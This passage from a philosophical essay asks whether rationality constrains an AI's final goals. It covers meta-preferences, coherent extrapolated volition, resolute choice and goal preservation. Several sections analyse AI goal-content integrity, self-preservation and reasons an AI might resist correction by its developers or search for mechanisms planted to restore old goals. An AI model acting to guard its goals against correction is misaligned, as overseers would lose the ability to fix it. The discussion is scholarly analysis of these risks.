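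People often fail at the later steps too. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe someone who judges that they should go back to work on a conference paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. We can call this person irrational, but that doesn't make them go back to work. Similarly, proving that an AI's goal was irrational would not change the goal unless the AI was already disposed to respond to such proofs.

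### Could an AI reason its way to ethical goals?

Petersen accepts that intelligence is skill at finding means to goals, but thinks that a superintelligence might tend towards ethical goals because it would have to work out what its goals are. Programmers who tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible have not said whether the total includes staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because all the people and paper have been turned into clips. They can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI must learn the answers.

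It is hard to see how an AI could learn a final goal. If it corrects its paperclip goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen proposes that coherence can serve as the standard without being a goal itself. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer warm company to money, he may be working out what a vague aim such as happiness amounts to by fitting it together with his other beliefs and desires.

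On this view, coherence also extends over time, which is why Hortense hardly seems to be a single agent. Software can split and copy itself, so a paperclip AI would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its work. It would want both of them to keep its goals. Petersen then argues that the AI would also see itself as a descendant of its human designers, who built it to serve their own goals. The designers wanted paperclips that people could use. Their goals are not sharply separate from other people's, so the AI would look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this search plausibly is ethical reasoning.

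Petersen's argument depends on the premise, which he identifies as his own addition, that coherence requires an AI to respect its makers' goals. An agent has an instrumental reason to want its successors to share its goals, because they are then more likely to achieve those goals, but it has no general instrumental reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. For example, a woman who knows that her parents raised her to be a doctor can become a musician without being incoherent.

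Petersen could answer that the musician already knows what she wants, while the AI is still finding out. But there may be many coherent ways to make a vague goal precise. The AI could decide, for instance, that a paperclip is whatever paperclip-shaped object it can make most cheaply. Developers can also give an AI complicated goals by training it, without asking it to reason about what they intended. Petersen suggests that an AI trained on many reward signals would have to balance them against one another, which he considers a form of coherence reasoning. But this balancing would make the AI's goals fit the signals, which may not match what the developers wanted.

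He also concedes that the argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to program directly, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because the argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. For example, five independent claims that are each 80% likely have about a one in three chance of all being true. Even this estimate looks too high, since instrumental rationality gives little support to the claim about predecessors.

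### Building machines that respond to reasons

If an AI won't find good ends through intelligence alone, designers might try to build in the ability to recognise them. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) propose this as an improvement on computer scientist Stuart Russell's ideas. Russell objects to giving machines fixed objectives because people, like King Midas, rarely specify exactly what they want. He wants machines to try to learn people's objectives while remaining uncertain about them, which would give the machines an incentive to ask before acting and to let people switch them off.

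Wright and Sparks reply that what people want is not always good. They think a machine should also judge which ends are worth pursuing, and that it is not really intelligent if it satisfies pointless human wishes, however skilfully. Whether such a machine is intelligent depends on how one defines intelligence. A machine that failed their test could still be very good at achieving its goals, which is the ability Bostrom's definition is meant to capture.

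Wright and Sparks's proposal needs two premises that instrumental rationality does not supply. There must be reasons, independent of what people want, for having certain ends, and engineers must be able to build a machine that recognises those reasons and acts on them. Wright and Sparks believe that their proposal would explain why a machine should be uncertain about its ends, and what kind of uncertainty it needs. But unlike a machine that is unsure what people want, one that is unsure what is good has a reason to ask them only if it trusts their judgement. If the neighbours voted to leave the disused plot bare, and the machine was confident that a garden would be better, it might see no reason to defer to them.

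Humeans could still support part of the proposal, because designers can give a machine ends they consider good, and teach it to question foolish instructions, without believing that every rational agent must share those ends.

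## Can preferences about preferences select the right goals?

People often criticise their desires using only their own standards. Suppose a smoker called Ruth wants a cigarette most of the time but wishes she didn't. She would agree that her desire to smoke is a bad one. A Humean can accept this criticism because it comes from another of Ruth's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers use such second-order preferences to criticise desires that Hume put beyond criticism. If an AI could judge its goals in the same way, its preferences about preferences ("meta-preferences") might lead it to better ones.

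### Wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the ability to want or not want one's own desires is an essential difference between persons and other creatures. He was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to move them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for heroin, in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Ruth does have a second-order volition, because she wants her desire for good health to determine what she does, so she feels beaten when she lights a cigarette, even though she also wants to smoke it.

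Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton smoker might be torn between the desire for cigarettes and the desire for health, and might plan cleverly to get cigarettes, but wouldn't care which one they acted on. An agent can therefore be excellent at finding means without having any view about its ends.

Richard Jeffrey brought the idea into decision theory in 1974. He treated a statement such as "Ruth prefers smoking to not smoking" as something that Ruth could herself rank. If S stands for smoking and N for not smoking, she has two preferences:

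S ≻ N

(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

The second line means that she would rather have a preference for not smoking. The two lines are consistent because the first ranks acts and the second ranks preferences.

The economist Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, went further and proposed ranking whole rankings. If Ruth can spend her break on a cigarette, a coffee or a walk, there are six ways to put these in order, and she can rank the six. She might most like to be someone who puts the walk first and the cigarette last, but settle for becoming someone who puts coffee first. Economists usually give a person a single ordering and expect it to describe their interests, their welfare, their choices and their idea of what they should do. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, remarked that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". (Sen also wanted to make room for commitment,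 in the sense of acting on a principle against one's own preference.)

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick used meta-preferences as a test of rationality. He suggested that rational people satisfy the usual axioms and prefer to satisfy them. They also want whatever they need in order to have preferences and act on them, such as staying alive, and they have no preferences they would prefer to be without. Nozick regarded this as only a small step beyond Hume. Ruth fails the last condition, but the madman who wants a nuclear war might pass all of them if he is pleased to be the way he is.

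### One ranking over richer outcomes

In decision theory, meta-preferences have no special authority to overrule ordinary preferences. Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, describes a possible world as a pair (s, e), where s is the agent's mental state, including its preferences, and e is the state of its environment. An ordinary preference compares worlds that differ in e, and a meta-preference compares worlds that differ in s. Both are preferences between worlds, so the axioms of decision theory treat them alike.

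Ruth's case has four possible outcomes, and she might value them like this:

| | Ruth prefers to smoke | Ruth prefers not to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 0.6 | 0 |
| She doesn't smoke | 0.2 | 1 |

While she has the craving, she would rather smoke, because smoking is worth 0.6 to her and not smoking is worth 0.2. But if she acts on whichever preference she has, having the craving is worth 0.6 and being without it is worth 1, so she would rather be without it. One utility function represents both preferences, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem she satisfies all four axioms.

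Suppose a clinic offers her a free treatment that has a 50% chance of removing the craving and otherwise changes nothing. The treatment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 without it, so she should book it. If refusing tonight's cigarette would do nothing to weaken the craving, she should also smoke it, because her meta-preference only matters to choices that can change what she wants.

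On this account, Ruth's preferences don't conflict. To find a conflict, we need an extra rule, such as Nozick's condition that people shouldn't have preferences they would prefer to be without. Ruth breaks that rule, but she could comply with it either by losing the craving or by ceasing to mind it. *It's Easy Being Free* makes this point about Frankfurt's theory with the example of a woman who could use therapy to bring her desires into line with her second-order volitions, but could equally revise those volitions to fit the desires she already has. Frankfurt himself describes a willing addict whose two levels of desire agree perfectly, since he is delighted to be addicted and would restore the craving if it faded.

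A higher-level preference should not win merely because it is more reflective. Letting the higher level win gives the right answer for Ruth, but consider a man who loves other men and wishes he didn't, because his upbringing taught him that such love is wicked. Most of us would hope that he loses the wish and keeps the love. Watson (1975) notes in *Free Agency* that people can be as estranged from attitudes they absorbed in childhood as from their appetites, and can side with the appetite. We decide these two cases differently because we think smoking is bad for Ruth and love is good for the man, not because of the levels of their preferences.

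### Two goals that each endorse themselves

People also find it hard to change what they want by choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras he has to sell. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car fitted with all of them. He remembers why he came to like them, so he doesn't act on the preference, and Millgram concludes that it was never a real one. An AI that could edit its own code might not have this trouble, but that leaves open whether it would choose a better goal.

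Suppose an AI is about to take charge of the disused plot and can first rewrite its goal to be either of the two from the earlier example, G (garden 1, factory 0.6, bare ground 0) or its opposite, F (garden 0, factory 0.4, bare ground 1). The AI has a 90% chance of producing whatever it likes best, and otherwise the plot becomes a factory. It will therefore probably produce a garden if it chooses G and clear the ground if it chooses F.

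| Goal the AI has now | Expected utility of having G from now on | Expected utility of having F from now on |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| F | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 |

A goal is reflectively stable if an agent that has it, and is able to change it, would choose to keep it. G and F are both reflectively stable, and thinking for longer doesn't change that. If the AI with G asks whether it is good that it prefers to keep G, it will answer by working out what would happen to the plot, and will get 0.96 again.

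If the AI gives the two goals equal weight, it has no reason to prefer any of the three outcomes. A garden is worth (1 + 0)/2, a factory (0.6 + 0.4)/2 and bare ground (0 + 1)/2, which all equal 0.5. Someone might still object that the AI should judge the goals impartially, rather than judging each by its own standard. But to choose between them it would need a further preference, and we could ask where that one came from.

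Ruth can want to be rid of her preference because she cares about the craving as well as the smoking. The AI cares only about the plot, so it values a goal only for what it will lead to. But it won't always keep its current goal. If a contrary neighbour would take over the plot and be certain to plant a garden, but only once the AI had stopped wanting one, the AI with G would do better to give G up, because 1 is more than 0.96. It would still be giving up G because it wants a garden.

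Stability does rule out some goals, such as the goal of having some other goal. *Rational choice* argues that a stability test constrains ends as well as means, though the test would allow even circular preferences. But many ends that conflict with one another can still pass. Stability would help to preserve a good goal, but it would also give an AI with a bad goal a reason to resist correction by its developers.

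### Stopping the regress

Why would Ruth's second-order volition make her desire for health more truly her own? Watson points out that the volition is itself only a desire, so it just adds another desire to the conflict. Ruth could be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them wins. A third-order desire would settle that only if she cared about her third-order desires, and so on.

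Frankfurt anticipated this regress and thought a person could end it by committing decisively to a desire. If someone wants without reservation to be moved by their desire to concentrate on their work, and is asked whether they want to want that, they can reply that the question doesn't arise. Watson calls this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher doesn't explain why the stopping point has any authority. He adds that if commitment is what gives a desire its authority, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and the higher levels are unnecessary.

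Frankfurt kept revising his answer. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles shifted towards the question of whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of their higher-order attitudes. Frankfurt eventually settled on "satisfaction", which means having no inclination to change how one's desires are arranged. Because satisfaction is the absence of an urge and not another desire, it needs no further endorsement. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that Frankfurt's attempts stop the regress but argues that they fail to explain what makes someone a person. They also fail to determine which goals are right, since the AI with goal G and the AI with goal F are both completely satisfied.

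Watson replaces the levels with a distinction between desiring and valuing. A person's values are the principles and ends they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, define a good and defensible life. Nobody can reject all their values at once, because rejecting some means judging them by others. This ends the regress more naturally than Frankfurt's commitment does. But the regress then ends at whatever values the person already has, and Watson gives no argument that everyone's values would be the same.

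Other philosophers look at how a desire arose. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts "structural" theories like Frankfurt's with "procedural" ones, which it associates with Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. On a procedural theory, a desire implanted by a hypnotist might not count as a person's own, even if that person was content with it. This seems an improvement, but it requires a standard for good and bad ways of acquiring desires. If the standard is one the agent accepts, we can ask how the agent came to accept it. If it applies whether or not the agent accepts it, it is a requirement on ends of the kind that Humeans reject.

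### What people want to want depends on who asks

Meta-preferences might still be useful to designers. An AI meant to serve Ruth has to decide whether to buy her cigarettes or help her stop, and it seems sensible to ask which of her desires she endorses. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has explored this approach and its difficulties.

One difficulty is that people's meta-preferences are often unformed. In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong imagines someone who doesn't want to live beyond 100 but who will, every year, want to live until the next. Following the yearly preference would mean living forever, which conflicts with the long-term one. An AI that plans this person's diary must send them to one of two philosophers. One will persuade them to follow their long-term preferences and the other their short-term ones, and whichever they meet first will convince them permanently.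 An AI instructed to satisfy this person's considered preferences can't use those preferences to choose the philosopher, because its choice will determine what they are.

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong nevertheless tries to build meta-preferences into a system that learns human values. The system starts with the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals, then corrects them for bias. Something counts as a bias only if the person sees it as one at some level. It might be an influence they would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry, or a failure to meet a standard they want their decisions to meet, such as consistency over time. Ruth's behaviour reveals a preference for buying cigarettes, but the system would treat her craving as a bias because she wishes to be free of it.

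Armstrong has to settle several matters by assumption:

- Higher levels overrule lower ones. Armstrong would like something subtler, because a wish to stop procrastinating is good but not if acting on it destroys the person's imagination. It isn't clear how to set the weights.
- The levels stop at preferences about preferences about preferences about preferences. Armstrong worries that with an unlimited number the answers might not converge.
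- The AI learns from data it can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, so that it has no opportunity to shape what it is measuring.

Letting higher-level preferences override lower-level ones can at least give sensible results when there are enough levels. Many people would like their choice between two things not to depend on what else is available. But someone who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake would take a different slice if the largest were gone. Most of us think the politeness is fine and the principle should make an exception for it. In Armstrong's terms, this is a third-level preference that overrides the second-level principle in favor of the first-level preference for being polite.

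Using only old data works less well, because a year of behaviour reveals few meta-preferences. The AI could work out what the person would have endorsed if asked, but the result would depend on the questions. Ruth might say yes to "Would you like to be free of this craving?" and also to "Should you be the one who decides which pleasures are worth the risk?" Both answers would be sincere, and an AI could use either to justify what it does about the cigarettes. Armstrong's aim is therefore modest. The AI should stay close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly about and look for a set of preferences good enough for humans to survive and flourish, rather than the true one.

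### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004). Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes humanity would have if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. The AI should act where those wishes agree, and it should work out what they are in the way people would wish.

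In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If we give him box B, we ignore his request but do what he would have asked for had he known more. A Humean would have no objection, since only a belief was wrong. Making Ruth more like the person she wishes she were is a bigger change, because it changes a desire to fit a meta-preference. Letting humanity grow up together for longer could change the meta-preferences too.

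Yudkowsky offers this as a target for designers and doesn't claim that every rational agent would reach the same result. If we applied the procedure to a population that cared only about paperclips, the result would presumably be a goal of making paperclips. Any good sense in the results for human beings has to come from the people themselves.

The designers would also have to make several choices before the AI could begin:

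- Whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would start with all living human beings, which leaves out animals, the dead and people not yet born unless the living would want to include them.
- What people learn, and in what order. The person with two philosophers to meet would end up with different preferences depending on the order of the appointments.
- Which wishes about their own characters to use. The man who is ashamed of loving men wishes he were different, and it matters whether the AI corrects his beliefs about wickedness before or after it grants the wish.
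- How far to go. A version of Ruth who has thought for a thousand years may want things that the present Ruth would find repellent.
- How much agreement is enough, and how to weigh a mild wish that most people share against a strong one that few do.

Yudkowsky's partial answer to the worry about order is that the AI should treat the result as uncertain and hold back if small changes to the procedure produce very different wishes. This caution is valuable, but someone has to decide which changes count as small and how much variation is too much. Holding back also has consequences. The person who is undecided about living past 100 will die if the AI could extend their life but does nothing.

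His other answer is to let the extrapolated people settle these questions themselves. This may help with details, but using a procedure to choose itself raises the same problem as goals G and F. Suppose that whether people meet the long-term or the short-term philosopher first, they come to think that order is the proper one. The people the AI consults will then approve of whichever order it used, so the designers have to pick the starting procedure. Perhaps most reasonable starting points would lead people to similar conclusions, in which case the choice would matter little, but nobody has been able to test this. Yudkowsky later advised against attempting anything so complicated with the first very powerful AI.

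## Does rationality require an agent to stand by its plans and goals?

Ruth could stop smoking while still wanting to smoke. She might refuse cigarettes on principle because she promised her daughter she would, or she might lock her money away so that she can't buy any. People call both of these commitment, but Sen uses the word for the first kind, where a person acts on a principle against their own preference. The second kind is binding oneself to a plan. If reason required agents to honour their commitments, it might settle some questions about goals that the axioms leave open.

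### Acting on a principle

In *Rational Fools*, Sen contrasts commitment with sympathy. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes them feel ill is acting from sympathy. Someone who feels no worse for hearing about it, but thinks it is wrong and tries to stop it, is acting from commitment. A drug that erased the memory would solve the sympathetic person's problem but not the committed person's.

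Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy politely lets the other choose, and is annoyed when the other boy takes the large apple. The other boy asks which apple he would have taken. When the polite boy says the small one, the other replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. This would be a fair reply if the polite boy liked small apples better, but not if he wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one on principle.

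Many economists would say that we can write the principle into the polite boy's utility function. Suppose he gets 3 units of pleasure from the large apple and 2 from the small one. He takes the large apple when alone and the small one in company. No utility function that depends only on the apple fits both choices, so we subtract 2 units whenever he takes the large apple from someone else.

| | Pleasure | Penalty | Utility |
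|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, large apple | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alone, small apple | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| In company, large apple | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| In company, small apple | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The boy now maximises utility in both situations. This description predicts well which apple he will take at the next picnic, but it doesn't explain why he takes it. We chose the penalty after learning about his principle, and any penalty greater than 1 would have fitted. If he had grabbed the large apple, we would have set the penalty at 0 and fitted his behaviour equally well. Maurice had the same freedom when he redescribed his holidays.

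A penalty of 2 also implies that the boy would take the large apple if it gave him more than 4 units of pleasure. Some principled people would refuse no matter how much pleasure it gave them. If the boy would give up any amount of pleasure to avoid even a tiny risk of being rude, his preferences violate the continuity axiom and no expected utility function represents them.

For anyone designing an AI to serve people, the most serious loss concerns those people's welfare. The boy's utility combines what he enjoys with what he thinks he owes to others. An AI assistant that had only seen him choose in company might conclude that he likes small apples and buy him more. An assistant that knew the whole function would see that he can reach a utility of 3 when alone but only 2 in company, and might start keeping his friends away. We can't tell from the numbers whether he would be grateful or horrified.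 DesRoches draws a similar distinction in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, noting that a preference may be only a comparison, while people who value something also see it as giving them reasons to act.

So we have good reason to keep Sen's distinction, but it doesn't help us choose between principles. A man who keeps up a family feud on principle, though he would much rather make peace with his neighbours, is as committed as the polite boy.

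### Three ways to face temptation

Binding oneself to a plan matters most when one's preferences will change. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who has worked all morning and wants to spend five minutes on social media. They know that once they log on they will want to stay for thirty, and that their original preferences will return after they log off.

| | At 1:00 | At 1:05, if online | At 1:31 |
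|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Middle | No visit | 5 minutes | No visit |
| Worst | 30 minutes | No visit | 30 minutes |

Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of agent by how they handle such cases. A naive agent (DesRoches calls it "myopic") picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will carry it out. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and takes them as given when planning, using the backward induction that protected the academic from simple money pumps. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and then follows it, even if it later prefers something else.

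To compare their results, suppose that at 1:00 a five-minute visit is worth 10 units, no visit is worth 6 and a thirty-minute visit is worth 0. At 12:59, a sophisticated agent might also be able to install an app that will log it off after five minutes. Installing the app subtracts 1 unit.

| Agent | What it does | Value by its 1:00 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Logs on for five minutes, then stays for thirty | 0 |
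| Sophisticated, no app | Foresees that it would stay, so never logs on | 6 |
| Sophisticated, with app | Installs the app, logs on and has to leave at 1:05 | 9 |
| Resolute | Logs on and leaves at 1:05 | 10 |

The naive agent does what it most wants at each moment but gets the outcome it wanted least, because it was wrong about what it would do at 1:05. The sophisticated agent avoids the worst outcome but can't get the best one. It should install the app if the app costs less than 4 units, which is how much more it values a short visit than no visit.

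Installing the app is a commitment in the binding sense, as is Odysseus's order that his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the more ordinary example of a worker who joins a pension scheme that requires a month's notice to leave. In each case, people change the options they will have later, or the consequences of choosing them. Nobody disputes that this can be rational, because they are using suitable means to an end they have at the time. The resolute agent's commitment is more controversial, because only its earlier decision holds it to its plan.

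### Is it rational to be resolute?

The philosopher Edward McClennen argues that agents should be resolute when both their present and future selves would otherwise miss out on something. The log-on example meets this condition. At 1:00 the agent prefers a short visit to no visit, and it still does once online, though it would then like a long visit even more. If the agent can't trust itself to leave, it won't log on, and will miss a short visit that both its present and future selves would prefer to none.

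DesRoches applies the same reasoning to Joe, who is committed to his health and knows that the cake in a cafeteria will tempt him. A sophisticated Joe drinks a litre of water before he goes in, which is uncomfortable but reduces his craving. A resolute Joe just decides to take the fruit and takes it. Resoluteness would therefore spare Joe the discomfort, provided that he is capable of it.

But at 1:05 the agent prefers staying online for thirty minutes to leaving. It has already logged on, so it no longer needs to trust itself to leave. If instrumental rationality consists in taking suitable means to the ends one has, the agent should stay. The resolute agent leaves anyway, acting against its present preference as Sen's committed person does, and we can ask why reason should require that.

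McClennen and another philosopher, David Gauthier, answer that we should judge ways of deliberating rather than single acts. They apply this to a puzzle invented by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to keep the money.

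Most people would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars. But someone who always does what serves them best at the time knows that they won't drink it once the money is in the bank, so they can't sincerely intend to, and they get nothing. Someone who sticks to plans they did well to adopt can form the intention, and ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that the second way of deliberating is the rational one, and that a person who has adopted the plan is rationally required to drink.

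Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because drinking the toxin gains the person nothing. The puzzle does show that a person can benefit from being the kind who would drink it, but it doesn't follow that drinking it is rational. Parfit gives an example that shows why. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time, and he tells the robber to go ahead and kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what the man says under its influence rational.

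Gauthier and McClennen could point out that the man has lost the ability to deliberate, while the person with the toxin is thinking clearly. That difference is real, but they still need the premise that an act is rational whenever it comes from the most useful way of deliberating. A critic who judges each act by its own results will reject that premise.

The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a more moderate view. He thinks there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan unless something is wrong with it, and that planners should take seriously how they will feel when the plan is over. The person who stays online for thirty minutes will regret it at 1:31, so they should leave at 1:05. Someone who pours the toxin away with a million dollars in the bank will presumably regret nothing, so this argument doesn't require them to drink it.

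Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter so much even in cases of temptation. Someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web can always browse for one more second and still finish, but they will never finish if they keep browsing. They have to stop early enough to finish, but they don't need to have picked the moment in advance.

Pettigrew objects that strict resoluteness would stop people from ever acting on new preferences. If you could choose a plan for your whole life, you would pick the one that best suited your preferences at the time and then have to follow it until you died. Pettigrew sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control. We tend to side with the earlier self in the log-on example because the temptation is brief and rather trivial. Few people would side with the earlier self of a student who planned at eighteen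 never to have friends outside the family, but who now has some and wants to keep them. Resoluteness always favours the preferences that came first, but how to weigh earlier preferences against later ones is a separate problem.

Engineers might be able to build an AI that always follows its plans, whether or not rationality requires it. The policy that protected the charity's AI from money pumps is a mild kind of resoluteness, but it never made the AI act against a preference.

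### Why an agent might protect its goals

People who expect an AI to stand by its final goals usually assume that it will be sophisticated, not resolute. In a well-known thought experiment, retold by erratio on LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him and leave his other values alone. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want his future self to kill people. Like the AI choosing between goals G and F, he judges the change by his current values, and he refuses for the same reason that the sophisticated agent doesn't log on.

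Omohundro makes a similar argument about machines. An AI that can rewrite its own software has to be careful in doing so, because a small change to its goals would affect everything it did afterwards. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving AI to adopt the goal of burning books, the AI would go from serving its original goal to working against it. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to work out exactly what their goals are and to guard them.

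Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and thinks that for software it may be more fundamental than survival. An AI that wants paperclips might not mind being deleted as long as a copy with the same goal carries on, but it would mind being kept running with a different goal. The argument applies only to final goals, since an agent will routinely change its intermediate goals as it learns more about how to achieve the final ones.

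### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. They separate means-rationality (taking suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Bostrom and Omohundro rely only on means-rationality. An agent violates it by failing to take a required means to a goal it has, and Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal is never in itself such a failure.

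In a simple version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. On the first evening she can press a button that will preserve this goal overnight. If she doesn't, she knows she will wake up without the goal and leave the wall unfinished. Suppose she doesn't press it. On the first day she has the goal and paints. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. According to the argument, she isn't instrumentally irrational at any moment.

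The natural objection is that Marian is irrational on the first evening, because she still wants the wall to be blue, knows that it won't be unless she presses the button, and doesn't press it. Southan and colleagues call this the "delay objection". They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself of something she will need, for instance by pouring away her paint, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself. An agent that has given up a goal can't fail to achieve it while still having it, so they think the agent does nothing wrong by its own standards.

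This exception is hard to defend, because means-rationality concerns whether people take the means to their ends, not whether they still have those ends when they fail to achieve them. Suppose a woman wants her daughter to inherit her house and knows this won't happen unless she signs a will, but for no particular reason she never signs it. By the time her plan fails she will be dead and have no goals, but her failure to sign was still irrational. Southan and colleagues could say that their exception covers only people who abandon their goals, not people who die. They would then need another reason for the exception, since neither Marian nor this woman still has her goal when it fails.

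They might look for support in the idea that people can always escape incoherence by giving up an end, as Jo could by no longer intending to kill Jay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on a "wide-scope" reading, the requirement forbids only a combination of attitudes: having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. Someone in this position can intend the means, drop the end or give up the belief. (Critics object that these don't seem equally rational, especially giving up a belief just because it is inconvenient.)

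The wide-scope reading allows Marian to change her mind about the wall on the first evening and then ignore the button. But it doesn't allow her to ignore the button while she still wants the wall to be blue, even if she loses that goal the next morning.

Southan and colleagues' argument, however, draws attention to an assumption about what goals are like. Suppose an AI makes ten objects a day for two days. It makes paperclips on the first day. That evening, it can either keep its goal and make more paperclips on the second day, or switch to wanting cakes and make cakes instead. Whether it should keep its goal depends on how it scores the two futures.

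| What the AI counts | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made on either day | 20 | 10 |
| Objects that it wants at the time it makes them | 20 | 20 |
| Paperclips made on the first day | 10 | 10 |

An AI that counts paperclips on both days has a clear reason to keep its goal. An AI that counts only the first day's paperclips has no reason to care what it wants afterwards. An AI that scores each day by the goal it has that day doesn't mind switching to cakes, and would prefer to switch to something even easier to obtain, such as grains of sand.

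All three ways of scoring the future are coherent, so the axioms alone don't require an AI to protect its goals. But Bostrom explicitly assumes a final goal that extends into the future, and the usual argument for goal preservation is correct for an AI that has such a goal and judges the future by it. If it gave up the goal, it would be choosing ten paperclips over twenty. Southan and colleagues are therefore right that means-rationality doesn't require every possible agent to preserve its goals, but they are wrong if they think that an agent like Marian makes no mistake. Which kind of agent developers will build depends on training, which might produce AI systems that guard their goals even if rationality didn't require it.

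### When changing a goal serves it

Even an agent that cares about the whole future sometimes has a reason to change its goals, as the AI with goal G did when its contrary neighbour would plant a garden only if the AI stopped wanting one. Bostrom and Omohundro list several other cases. An agent might value having a certain goal for its own sake, as when someone wants to become more compassionate. It might delete part of a very long utility function to save memory, if that part is unlikely ever to affect a decision. An agent with several final goals might also do better overall without one of them, like Amelia, whose desire for a healthy relationship with her mother prevented her from achieving anything else. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that self-preservation may help an agent achieve one goal without helping it achieve its final goals taken together.

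An agent may also accept a changed goal to avoid something worse. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that a defeated military system would rather let its enemies change some of its goals than be destroyed. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products.

The most important case is making agreements that others can trust. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI that promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. Suppose the AI wants paperclips and Alice has some wire. If she lends it the wire, it can make 10 paperclips, but rewarding her would leave it with 6. If she refuses, it can make only 2.

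Once the AI has Alice's wire, it will end up with 10 paperclips if it doesn't pay her and 6 if it does, so it won't pay. Alice can foresee this, so she keeps her wire and the AI makes only 2 paperclips. Suppose instead that the AI first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 paperclips, and lets Alice check the change. Breaking its promise is now worth 10 − 5 = 5 and keeping it is worth 6. Alice lends the wire, the AI pays her, and it ends up with 6 paperclips. By its original goal this is better than 2, so it was right to change its utility function.

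This achieves what resolute choice was supposed to, without requiring the AI to act against its preference when the time comes. It also resembles writing a principle into the polite boy's utility function, except that the AI actually acquires a new motive, and we can see why.

The method works only if Alice can verify the change. A good reputation may not persuade her, because an AI that can rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating. It could break its word and later regain people's trust by visibly adopting a motive for honesty. Miller and colleagues also imagine an AI that searches for a hidden mechanism it fears its past self planted to restore its old goal. It does this to protect its new goal, just as it would once have protected the old one.

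Miller and colleagues think that an AI surrounded by equally powerful rivals might have to trade away most of its original goal to win their trust, and that all the survivors might end up with almost the same utility function. They regard this as a counterexample to a strong version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in any environment. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment, since an AI without serious rivals, for instance, would have no need to change its goal.

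This is probably the closest that instrumental rationality comes to determining an agent's final goals. But the goals it favours depend on what other agents will reward or punish, and they needn't be good ones. Alice's wire gave the AI a reason to become honest. Omohundro describes an agent that adopts a desire for revenge, even if taking it would greatly harm the agent, to deter attackers. If the AI's most powerful neighbours trusted only those who shared their cruelty, it would have the same kind of reason to become cruel.

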